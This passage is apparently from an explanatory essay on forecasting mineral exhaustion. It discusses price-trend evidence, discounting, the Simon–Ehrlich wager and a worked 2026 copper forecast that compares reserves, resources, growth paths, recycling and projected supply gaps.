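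In their view, a mineral is unlikely to be near exhaustion if its production is not falling, its reserves-to-production ratio is not falling and its price is not rising. To test for trends, they took the yearly change in the logarithm of each series, which is close to the percentage change, and treated it as a constant plus noise:

$$\ln y_t - \ln y_{t-1} = \beta + u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the price, production or ratio in year $t$, $\beta$ is its average yearly growth, and $u_t$ is that year's deviation from the average. The series has a trend if $\beta$ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. They used yearly changes because a boom or a strike can shift a price for years, and fitting a straight line to the prices themselves could make such a shift look like a trend. They also removed extreme years and, in a separate test, let $\beta$ change partway through the series.

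Production of most minerals rose significantly, but only thallium showed a clear upward trend in price. Thallium, which ranks 46th of the 48 minerals by value, became more expensive in the early 1990s when US production shut down. The reserves-to-production ratio fell significantly only for iron ore and soda ash, because their production grew quickly, and both minerals became more expensive in the last ten years of the data. The median ratio stayed at around 50 years.

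Iron ore is an awkward exception because it is the most valuable of the 48 minerals. But IIED put iron ore's static index at 132 years in 1999, and companies with that much ore have little reason to prove more reserves.

Pretis and colleagues also estimated a common trend for all the minerals together:

| | Average change per year | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | +2.7% | 0.5 |
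| Price after inflation | +2.4% | 1.8 |
| Reserves-to-production ratio | −0.8% | 0.6 |

The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which for prices is a range from a fall of about 1 percent a year to a rise of about 6 percent. The data are therefore compatible with no trend, but also with a substantial one. Pretis and colleagues argue that their methods are sensitive enough to detect a price trend because they detected the growth in production. But production is much steadier than prices, so its trend is easier to detect. When they let each year's price change depend on the previous year's, the common price rise became significant at the 5 percent level, though not at the stricter 1 percent level.

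The common estimate, however, gives thallium, a $26 million market, about as much weight as copper, a $54 billion one. A few minor minerals can therefore pull up the average. The tests of individual minerals, which removed extreme years, showed hardly any price trends. The data show no sign of general scarcity, but a slow rise in prices could easily go undetected.

### Scarce minerals and abundant ones

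If geological scarcity affects prices, the scarcest minerals should have become more expensive relative to the others. Henckens, van Ierland and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Mineral resources: Geological scarcity, market price trends, and future generations*. They compared prices from 1900 to 2013 for geologically scarce minerals, such as antimony, molybdenum and zinc, and more abundant ones. Prices in that period gave no advance warning of exhaustion, and Henckens concluded in his interview with KIVI that "the market is not doing its job properly."

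Henckens suggests that the market's time horizon is too short. He writes that it is at most ten years for the London Metal Exchange and up to thirty for mining companies. He proposes an international agreement to create the scarcity that the market lacks, using annual extraction quotas. To make each mineral last a thousand years, countries would have to cut extraction from its 2010 level by 96 percent for antimony, 82 percent for zinc and 63 percent for copper. Countries that use the minerals would compensate those that mine them and would own whatever stayed in the ground.

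*Squaring the circle of the circular economy*, by Torres, Valero and colleagues, cites an estimate by Henckens's group that tripling the price of a raw material would make an average product at most about 10 percent more expensive. The estimate suggests that a moderate price rise would do little to reduce sales of these products, although manufacturers might still switch materials.

The comparison depends on which minerals count as scarce, and Henckens classified them using the disputed estimates of extractable resources. Taken alone, the lack of a rise in zinc's price could mean either that those estimates are far too low and zinc is not scarce, or that they are correct and the price has not reflected a real limit.

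### How discounting hides distant scarcity

A metal's price can stay almost flat for decades even if everyone knows the metal will run out. Suppose a metal costs $3,000 a tonne to extract and will last exactly 100 years, after which buyers will have to use a substitute that costs $13,000 a tonne. The last tonne of the metal will therefore sell for about $13,000, which is $10,000 more than it costs to extract.

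An owner would receive this $10,000 of scarcity value only after a century, so at 5 percent interest it is worth very little today:

$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{1.05^{100}} \approx \$76$$

Today's price is therefore $3,076, and scarcity adds only 2.5 percent to it. The scarcity value then grows by 5 percent a year, as Hotelling's rule requires. The last column of the table assumes that better technology also cuts the extraction cost by 1 percent a year.

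| Years until exhaustion | Scarcity value | Price with constant extraction cost | Price with falling extraction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $76 | $3,076 | $3,076 |
| 75 | $258 | $3,258 | $2,591 |
| 50 | $872 | $3,872 | $2,687 |
| 30 | $2,314 | $5,314 | $3,798 |
| 20 | $3,769 | $6,769 | $5,111 |
| 10 | $6,139 | $9,139 | $7,353 |
| 0 | $10,000 | $13,000 | $11,098 |

With a constant extraction cost, the price rises 26 percent in the first fifty years and more than triples in the next fifty. With a falling cost, it drops for about 36 years and takes about 60 years to return to its starting level. The economist Margaret Slade proposed in 1982 that mineral prices follow this kind of U-shaped curve.

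The early part of this rise would be hard to detect with statistical tests. With a constant extraction cost, the price rises by an average of 0.6 percent a year over the first 58 years, the length of the period Pretis and colleagues studied. That is a third of the standard error of their common price trend.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 2 percent, the same $10,000 is worth $1,380 today, and the price would already be 46 percent above the extraction cost. At 8 percent, the $10,000 is worth less than $5 today.

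### What a flat price rules out

Discounting makes a flat price much better evidence against an early exhaustion date than against a distant one. If the metal in the example had only 30 years left, scarcity would already add $2,314 to its price. A flat price therefore casts doubt on a forecast that a metal will run out within 20 or 30 years, provided owners know roughly how much is left and the alternatives are expensive. Beyond about 50 years, the current price is little help in judging a forecast, whether it assumes constant, linear or exponential consumption.

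The same final scarcity value would add about $200 a tonne to today's price of zinc, which Henckens expects to run out in 80 years, but only 58 cents a tonne to that of copper, which he expects to run out in 200. Discounting alone could explain why neither price has signalled exhaustion. It explains antimony's price less easily, because Henckens expects antimony to run out in 30 years. Either more antimony exists than he estimated, or owners are not looking ahead, or the final scarcity value will be small. Henckens provides some support for the last possibility when he writes that other flame retardants could replace antimony fairly easily, since a metal with a cheap substitute can run out without ever becoming expensive.

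A company that plans only thirty years ahead can still sell a deposit to another that plans for the thirty years after that, so today's price can reflect much later profits. Short planning horizons therefore do not fully explain the lack of a warning. Resale cannot have this effect if nobody has found the deposit yet, or if the owner fears losing the right to mine it. Even if resale worked perfectly, discounting would leave little scarcity value in today's price.

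Pretis and colleagues accept that scarcity may not raise prices until exhaustion is clearly near and substitutes are very limited. Their main conclusion, that near-term exhaustion is unlikely, is well supported. They are also right that the data show no sign of longer-term problems, but the data could hardly show such problems even if they were coming. Henckens is right that market prices will not conserve zinc for a thousand years. However, the lack of a warning is not evidence that zinc is running out, so the case for quotas depends on his estimate of the stock.

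Rising extraction costs could give an earlier warning, even if no one foresees exhaustion. *Findings and Implications*, another chapter of IIED's draft, relies on such a warning when it argues that signs of scarcity will appear long before serious shortages. This warning works well if ore quality declines gradually, but not if the cumulative supply curve has a cliff. The example above has such a cliff, and with a constant extraction cost, the price does not double until 24 years before exhaustion.

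If consumption were constant and did not respond to the price, about a quarter of the stock would then remain. If consumption grew by 2 percent a year, about 33 percent would remain with linear growth and about 44 percent with exponential growth. Twenty-four years is long enough to open new mines, but may not be long enough to develop a substitute and redesign everything that uses the metal.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

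The most famous attempt to settle the question with prices was a bet that lasted only ten years. The economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and let his opponent choose the materials and the period. The biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each, for the period from September 1980 to September 1990. Simon would pay the difference if the metals' inflation-adjusted prices rose, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they fell.

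All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60 percent and copper by around 20 percent, while nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper. The cheque was for about 58 percent of the original $1,000, but HumanProgress' *Luck or insight?* puts the real fall in price at 36 percent. The figures are consistent because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. Inflation alone would have raised the price of the metals to about $1,600, and $576 is 36 percent of that.

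Simon made his bet at a very good time. Ecorys' *Mapping resource prices* found that real prices of metals, fuels and other resources fell by 55 percent overall between 1980 and 1998, then rose steadily. Ending the bet a year earlier could have changed the result for individual metals, since nickel and chromium cost more in 1989 than in 1980.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the time, and the actual bet covered one of the 15 worst periods for him. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, analysed the bet as a financial investment and simulated many repetitions. A blog post, *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), quotes their estimate that Ehrlich would win 63 percent of the repetitions.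 Emmett and Grabowski also found that he would still have lost in the 1980s with a broader choice of resources, though he might have lost a few hundred dollars less.

HumanProgress replied by pricing the metals in hours of work, that is, by dividing their price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. The table compares the results.

| Test | Price measure | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
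| Kiel and colleagues, 98 ten-year periods | After inflation | 61% | 39% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 83 twenty-five-year periods | After inflation | 59% | 41% |
| Emmett and Grabowski, simulation | After inflation | 63% | 37% |
| HumanProgress, 110 ten-year periods | Hours of work | 46% | 54% |
| HumanProgress, 73 periods without war years | Hours of work | 30% | 70% |

The number of periods makes these tests look more precise than they are, because the periods overlap. Those ending in 1989 and 1990 share nine years of prices, and the 98 periods that Kiel and colleagues use contain only about ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by McClintick and Emmett, in which Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades and the century as a whole.

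Ehrlich's wins do not prove a steady upward trend either. He would have gained an average of 10.5 percent over ten years but only 13.8 percent over twenty-five, whereas steady growth at the ten-year rate would have given about 28 percent. Averaging percentage changes also exaggerates gains. A price that doubles and then halves ends where it started, but the average of its two changes, plus 100 percent and minus 50 percent, is a gain of 25 percent.

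Measuring prices in hours of work favours Simon because wages have grown so much. Between 1900 and 2019, the price of the five metals rose about thirtyfold in dollars while blue-collar pay rose more than 230-fold, so the metals became 87 percent cheaper in hours. Hours of work are a reasonable measure of what a worker gives up to buy metal, but they could miss growing scarcity. If a metal's real price rose by 1 percent a year and real wages by 2 percent, its price in hours would still fall.

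Excluding war years is harder to justify. Under the original contract, the bet was off if the United States was at war on the closing date. But HumanProgress counts the War on Terror as a war, which also removes some years when China's growth pushed up metal prices.

Over longer periods, the answer still depends on which dates are compared. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) uses inflation-adjusted prices up to 2024. In that year, copper cost more than in 1980 but less than in 1900, and the reverse was true of tin. An index of 42 commodities was below its 1980 level but had trended modestly upward since 1950, with large swings. Copper became more expensive again in 2025 and 2026, but that rise is too short to reveal much about the long run.

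Our World in Data gives more weight to how little the prices of the five metals have changed since 1900, while annual production of copper has grown fortyfold and that of nickel 250-fold. This is better evidence for Simon's view than his victory in 1990, because his argument was about the long run. It shows that new supply and technology have kept up with demand so far, but a metal with only a century of supply left could have the same price record.

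### Objections to price as a measure

Some critics object that prices are a poor measure of scarcity no matter how long the price record is. John Tilton answers several of them in the draft he wrote for IIED.

The economist Richard Norgaard argued that prices show scarcity only if the people who set them are well informed, and that otherwise prices are as likely to reflect "their ignorance as reality". Tilton replies that prices reflect the information available at the time, and that what matters is whether the market contradicts the best evidence for long. His reply is good for the next few decades, because companies have already drilled the deposits they expect to mine in that time, but it is weaker for the distant future, because hardly anyone studies deposits that are far from profitable.

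Torres and colleagues propose a physical measure that does not depend on what traders know. They imagine an Earth whose ores have all dispersed into ordinary rock, and calculate the energy needed to concentrate a mineral back to the grade found in today's mines. They suggest using this measure to set depletion charges that would raise prices well before reserves run out. The calculation measures how much energy rich ore saves compared with common rock, but not how much rich ore is left. Society would also never need to use that much energy if it could switch to a slightly poorer ore or a different material.

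The environmentalist Norman Myers objected in a debate with Simon that prices leave out the cost of pollution. Tilton agrees that producers should pay these costs, but doubts that governments accountable to voters would let them avoid paying on a massive scale for long. Leaving out these costs could also make prices rise either more slowly or faster than the full cost. Suppose a metal sells for $100 and causes $20 of unpaid damage. If the damage grows to $50 while the price stays the same, the full cost rises by 25 percent, from $120 to $150. If the law then makes producers pay $30 of the damage and the price goes up to $130, the price has risen by 30 percent since the start and the full cost by only 25 percent.

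Myers also argued that prices reflect only the wishes of people with money, and so almost entirely exclude those of two-fifths of the world. Tilton accepts that a more equal distribution of income would probably increase demand for materials, but replies that this affects the availability of minerals only when poor people can buy more. That is true of today's price, but a long-term forecast has to allow for poor people becoming richer. If India and Africa industrialise, their demand will deplete stocks that look ample at present rates of use.

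Future generations cannot buy anything today either. Critics say that if they could, society would discount later profits less and minerals would cost more. At 1 percent interest, the $10,000 of scarcity value a century away would be worth about $3,700 now, and the metal in the example would cost more than twice as much as at 5 percent. Tilton replies that future people's interests affect present prices only if living people take them into account. This explains why prices are low but does not answer the critics' claim that they should be higher.

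*Findings and Implications* gives a better reply by pointing out that later generations also inherit factories, schools, technology and the natural environment. They may be better off with less copper in the ground if the present generation invests what it earns from mining. According to figures it cites, minerals in the ground are worth only 3 to 7 percent as much as the tangible capital of the United States. But this low value partly reflects the same discounting the critics object to, and the argument depends on people investing the proceeds rather than spending them.

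## A full example: copper in 2026

Copper is a good example for a complete forecast because geologists have estimated how much remains undiscovered and analysts publish detailed demand projections. The forecast begins at the start of 2026.

### The stocks

Flanagan puts world mine production at 23 million tonnes in 2025 and reserves at 980 million, which gives a static index of 43 years. Output fell by nearly 1 percent in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026), so 23 million tonnes is still a fair starting rate.

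The resource figures date from 2015, when identified resources contained 1,500 million tonnes of unmined copper and undiscovered resources an estimated 3,500 million. Mines have extracted a little over 200 million tonnes since then, which leaves about 1,300 million tonnes in identified resources and a combined total of 4,800 million. Deposits found since 2015 should now count as identified rather than undiscovered, but this does not change the total.

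Many articles give identified resources as 2,100 million tonnes, but that figure includes 600 million tonnes already mined by 2015. Using it as the remaining stock would make the exhaustion date under exponential growth about 14 years too late.

Three more stocks complete the range. The smallest is 3,300 million tonnes, which combines the identified resources with only the 2,000 million tonnes of undiscovered copper that Meinert and colleagues considered economic in 2016. This total may be too low now that copper costs far more. The two largest stocks are the 89,000 million tonnes that Arndt and colleagues estimated and all the copper in the crust, about 1,500 trillion tonnes.

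### Two growth paths from one projection

The demand figures come from *Transition Metals Outlook 2026* (2026), an October report by BloombergNEF, which researches energy and its raw materials. According to EconoTimes' *Copper Demand Could Exceed Supply by 20 Million Metric Tons in 2050* (2026), the report projects that copper demand will grow by 61 percent from 2026 to 2050, reaching nearly 46 million tonnes. Demand in 2026 is therefore about 28.5 million tonnes.

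Two points do not determine a curve. Growth of 61 percent in 24 years can come from a constant percentage $r$ or from a constant yearly addition, written as a share $a$ of the 2026 level:

$$r = \frac{\ln 1.61}{24} \approx 0.0198 \qquad\qquad a = \frac{0.61}{24} \approx 0.0254$$

If mine output grows as fast as total demand, it reaches 37 million tonnes in 2050 in both scenarios. The exponential scenario increases output by 2.0 percent a year, compounded yearly, and the linear scenario increases annual output by about 585,000 tonnes each year.

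Nearly half of the projected growth in demand comes from electrified transport, which needs copper for motors, batteries, wiring and charging. BloombergNEF expects this use to rise by 244 percent, to 11.4 million tonnes. Data centres use much less copper, though they get more attention in the news. *AI boom pushes copper toward a supply crunch, BNEF warns* gives a BloombergNEF estimate that they could add 400,000 tonnes a year, or 1.4 percent of present demand. Subtracting that from the 2050 figure would delay exhaustion of all 4,800 million tonnes by less than a year.

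### The dates

The formulas for constant, linear and exponential consumption give these results:

| Copper stock | Million tonnes | Constant | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 980 | 2068 | 2056 | 2056 |
| Identified resources | 1,300 | 2082 | 2064 | 2063 |
| Identified resources and economic part of undiscovered | 3,300 | 2169 | 2099 | 2093 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 4,800 | 2234 | 2120 | 2108 |
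| Top 3.3 km of the crust (Arndt and colleagues) | 89,000 | about 5900 | about 2540 | 2245 |
| Crustal content | 1,500,000,000 | after 65 million years | after 72,000 years | 2735 |

Linear and exponential growth exhaust the reserves in the same year. Both paths pass through the same point in 2050, and the reserves run out less than seven years later, before the paths diverge much. Linear growth uses up the reserves about two and a half months sooner because the straight line lies slightly above the exponential curve between 2026 and 2050. By 2050, mines have extracted 720 million tonnes on the linear path and 707 million on the exponential path.

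After 2050, the exponential curve rises above the linear one. By 2100, mines would extract 100 million tonnes a year on the exponential path and 66 million on the linear one. A stock that lasts into the next century therefore runs out sooner under exponential growth. The 4,800 million tonnes would run out 12 years sooner, and the copper that Arndt and colleagues expect in the top 3.3 kilometres would run out about three centuries sooner.

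The linear date also depends on how the forecaster matches the two paths. If both started with a first-year increase of 2.0 percent, the linear path would use up the 4,800 million tonnes in 2129 instead of 2120. A linear path that starts with the same increase never catches up with the exponential one, so a path fitted to meet it in a later year has to start faster.

BloombergNEF's projection ends in 2050, so any later dates depend on growth that the firm has not forecast. On the exponential path, mines would be extracting 118 million tonnes a year, five times as much as today, when the 4,800 million tonnes ran out. If consumption instead stopped growing in 2050, the same stock would last until 2160, but reserves would still run out in 2057, only a year or so later than with continued growth.

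Other analysts expect different growth rates before 2050. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects about 7 million tonnes of additional demand by 2040, or roughly 1.5 percent growth a year. S&P Global's *Copper supply gap to widen 24% by 2040 as electrification accelerates* (2026) puts demand in 2040 at 42 million tonnes, which implies about 2.7 percent. If growth continued indefinitely, the 4,800 million tonnes would run out in 2120 at the IEA's rate and in 2096 at S&P Global's. That 24-year difference is smaller than the 52-year difference between assuming continued growth and assuming a plateau after 2050.

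### Rerunning the forecast with more scrap

BloombergNEF's demand figure includes copper from scrap. Mine production of 23 million tonnes is about 81 percent of the 28.5 million tonnes of demand, so scrap supplies roughly 19 percent. The table of dates starts from mine production, which already excludes scrap. Starting from total demand instead would give a date of about 2100 for the 4,800 million tonnes, eight years too early. Subtracting scrap from mine production would remove it twice and give 2117.

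Letting mine output grow as fast as demand assumes a constant recycled share. BloombergNEF's supply figures suggest this is reasonable. MiningMX's *Copper needs $332bn to avert global supply crunch* (2026) reports that Chile will produce 5.8 million tonnes in 2026, or 24 percent of mined supply, and 4.8 million in 2050, or 28 percent. Mined supply is therefore about 24 million tonnes in 2026 and 17 million in 2050. Subtracting these from total supply of 30 million and 25.7 million tonnes leaves nearly 6 million tonnes of scrap in 2026 and between 8 and 9 million in 2050. Demand grows at almost the same rate as scrap, and scrap meets about a fifth of it in both years.

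S&P Global expects somewhat more recycling, with 10 million tonnes of scrap in 2040, or 24 percent of demand. The next table uses the 4,800 million tonnes and assumes that scrap meets either this share of demand or 40 percent from 2026 onwards.

| Share of demand that scrap meets | Constant | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19%, as now | 2234 | 2120 | 2108 |
| 24% | 2247 | 2124 | 2110 |
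| 40% | 2306 | 2140 | 2120 |

Doubling the recycled share adds 72 years if consumption is constant but only 12 if it grows exponentially. By the scrap-share formula, even complete recovery would meet only 55 percent of demand if copper products last 30 years and demand grows 2 percent a year. With that recycled share, copper would run out in 2133 in the exponential scenario.

Some published recycling figures are unsuitable for this calculation. Flanagan reports that scrap provided about 30 percent of the copper supply in the United States in 2025. But of the 920,000 tonnes recovered, 760,000 were factory offcuts and only 160,000 came from discarded products. In an IEA scenario, recycling reduces the need for new copper mines by 40 percent by 2050. This is a share of new mining, so it cannot go into the formula as a share of demand.

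### The IEA's supply gap in 2035

In July 2026, the *Executive summary* of the IEA's yearly minerals outlook projected a copper supply deficit of 25 percent in 2035, two decades before reserves run out on either growth path. The two forecasts can both be right, because annual supply can fall short of demand while reserves remain in the ground.

The IEA adds up the expected output of existing mines and announced projects, then compares it with the newly mined copper the world will need. The total excludes mines that no company has announced, even if much is known about the deposit. Output from existing mines also falls as each one uses up its own ore. Further mines, recycling, substitution or lower consumption would have to cover the projected gap.

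On the exponential path, the world would need about 28 million tonnes of newly mined copper in 2035. A quarter less than that would be 21 million tonnes, slightly below present output. But even if mines met the full requirement every year through 2035, they would extract only about 254 million tonnes in total, leaving three-quarters of today's reserves and 95 percent of identified and undiscovered resources in the ground.

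The gap also responds quickly to investment. It was 30 percent in the 2025 outlook and shrank within a year because new projects advanced, which required no new discoveries of copper. Els (2026) reports in *Acid test* that the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia together added almost 650,000 tonnes to expected output in 2035, and Peru almost 300,000.

BloombergNEF forecasts a similar gap using a similar method. It expects a shortage to begin in 2028 and reach 20 million tonnes, or 44 percent of demand, in 2050. According to MiningMX's summary, "ample copper may lie underground" but companies are opening and expanding mines too slowly. Closing the gap would take $332 billion of investment in new mines. Even with that money, the gap would probably last until at least 2043, because a new mine takes 17 years on average to develop.

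If BloombergNEF's supply forecast is right, copper would run out later. With mined supply falling steadily from 24 million tonnes a year to 17 million, mines would extract about 500 million tonnes by 2050, leaving half of today's reserves. The exhaustion dates depend on mines always keeping up with demand, so a forecaster cannot expect both those dates and a severe supply gap.

Forecasts of the gap differ widely. BloombergNEF expects a shortage of only 8 percent of demand in 2035, according to 李's article *全球铜短缺或从2028年开始显现，2050年供需缺口恐达44%* on a Chinese financial news site. The IEA's 25 percent is a share of newly mined copper. If scrap met a fifth of demand, the IEA's gap would be about 20 percent of total demand, still more than twice BloombergNEF's figure. The forecasts also change from year to year. In December 2025, BloombergNEF (2025) put the start of the copper deficit in 2025, and its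 next edition moved it to 2028. The International Copper Study Group (ICSG) expects small surpluses of refined copper in 2026 and 2027.

In practice, a higher price would close any gap, partly by prompting some buyers to switch to substitutes. Flanagan lists aluminium for power cables, electrical equipment and car radiators; optical fibre for telecommunications; and plastic for water and drain pipes.

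### Which warning signs point to depletion

Copper has had record prices, major mine accidents, rising construction costs, falling ore grades and few recent discoveries. Depletion explains some of these much better than others, though people often cite all of them as signs that copper is running out.

The price is the weakest evidence. Copper averaged about $9,700 a tonne on the London Metal Exchange in 2025, passed $12,000 for the first time that December, and set a record above $14,500 in January 2026. In September, Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026) reported that analysts thought it could break $15,000 within days. The price peaked that month at $14,875. By 27 November it was $12,110, according to *LME伦铜涨幅扩大至2%，报12110.09美元/吨* (2026), a market bulletin in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. This was 19 percent below the peak but still 25 percent above the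 2025 average.

The amount of copper in the ground cannot have changed enough in under three months to explain such a fall. IANS attributes the September surge mainly to traders who moved copper into the United States in case the government imposed tariffs on it. World inventories were fairly high, but much of the metal was in American warehouses. The price then fell because of renewed tariff worries, a sell-off in technology shares and doubts about demand from artificial intelligence, according to MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026).

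Futures prices in September also fit a temporary squeeze better than approaching exhaustion. Copper for immediate delivery cost more than copper for delivery in three months. If owners had been saving copper for a scarcer future, as in Hotelling's theory, later delivery should have cost more. Three months is too short to test what owners expect for 2060, but the price difference does suggest that the squeeze was immediate.

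Disruptions are a separate cause of high prices. They removed 1.5 million tonnes of mine output in 2025, more than 6 percent of the total. That September, a deadly mudflow hit Grasberg, a huge mine in Indonesia, and its owner does not expect a full recovery until 2028. Flooding reduced output at Kamoa-Kakula in the Congo. In 2026, conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of the sulphur trade, and China banned exports of sulphuric acid, which more than 15 percent of the world's primary copper production depends on. The copper that these disruptions delayed is still in the ground, and mines can extract it later.

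Rising construction costs could be a sign of depletion, because poorer ore requires bigger plants. Els reports that the cost of adding a tonne of capacity at an existing mine has risen by 65 percent since 2020. Most of this increase must have another cause, because average ore grades have fallen by only about 1.5 percent a year since 1991, or about 40 percent in total. At that rate, a mine would have to process about 8 percent more rock per tonne of copper after five years. Costs that rise because of general inflation or a shortage of contractors can also fall again, but a mine cannot replace the rich ore it has used.

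The long decline in grades is better evidence. *Copper industry needs to invest $2.1 trillion over the next 25 years* attributes the 40 percent figure to the mining company BHP, which also expects a third to a half of world supply to face falling grades and ageing mines in the next decade. A 40 percent drop means mines process two-thirds more rock for each tonne of copper than in 1991. The decline is probably due partly to depletion and partly to better methods and higher prices, which made poorer rock worth mining and enlarged reserves over the same period.

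The recent lack of discoveries is the most worrying sign for long-term copper supply. According to Els, only 5 percent of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were discovered in the last ten. If discoveries had come at a steady pace, the share would be 29 percent. Explorers may already have found most of the large deposits near the surface.

Part of the decline may only reflect where companies spend their money. 李 cites analysts at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, who say investors have pressed mining companies to improve existing mines or merge with competitors instead of developing risky new ones. The IEA reports that copper-focused companies increased investment by 8 percent in 2025, while copper exploration spending held steady. A recent discovery can also look small for years until its owner has drilled enough to measure it. If exploration spending rose sharply for a decade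 and companies still found little, the case for depletion would be much stronger.

### Stating the result

Someone could take the first row of the table of dates and announce that copper will run out in 2056. The arithmetic would be correct, as it was for the 1972 table that had copper running out in 1991, but a reader would not learn that the date covers only reserves. A fuller statement gives the stock, the starting year, the growth path and the assumptions about recycling and price:

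Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025. Suppose that, from the start of 2026, mine output grows at the same rate as total copper demand, which BloombergNEF projects will rise by 61 percent by 2050, and that scrap continues to meet about a fifth of demand. Mines would then extract as much copper as today's reserves contain, 980 million tonnes, by about 2057, though companies will probably have added more copper to reserves by then. Identified and undiscovered resources contain an estimated 4,800 million tonnes, of which perhaps 3,300 million would be profitable to mine at 2016 prices. On the same assumptions, mines would extract the smaller amount by about 2090 if exponential growth continued after 2050, and the larger amount by about 2160 if output stopped growing in 2050. These dates ignore any effect of price on consumption, recycling, exploration or the grade of ore worth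 mining, and exclude copper deeper than the resource estimates cover.
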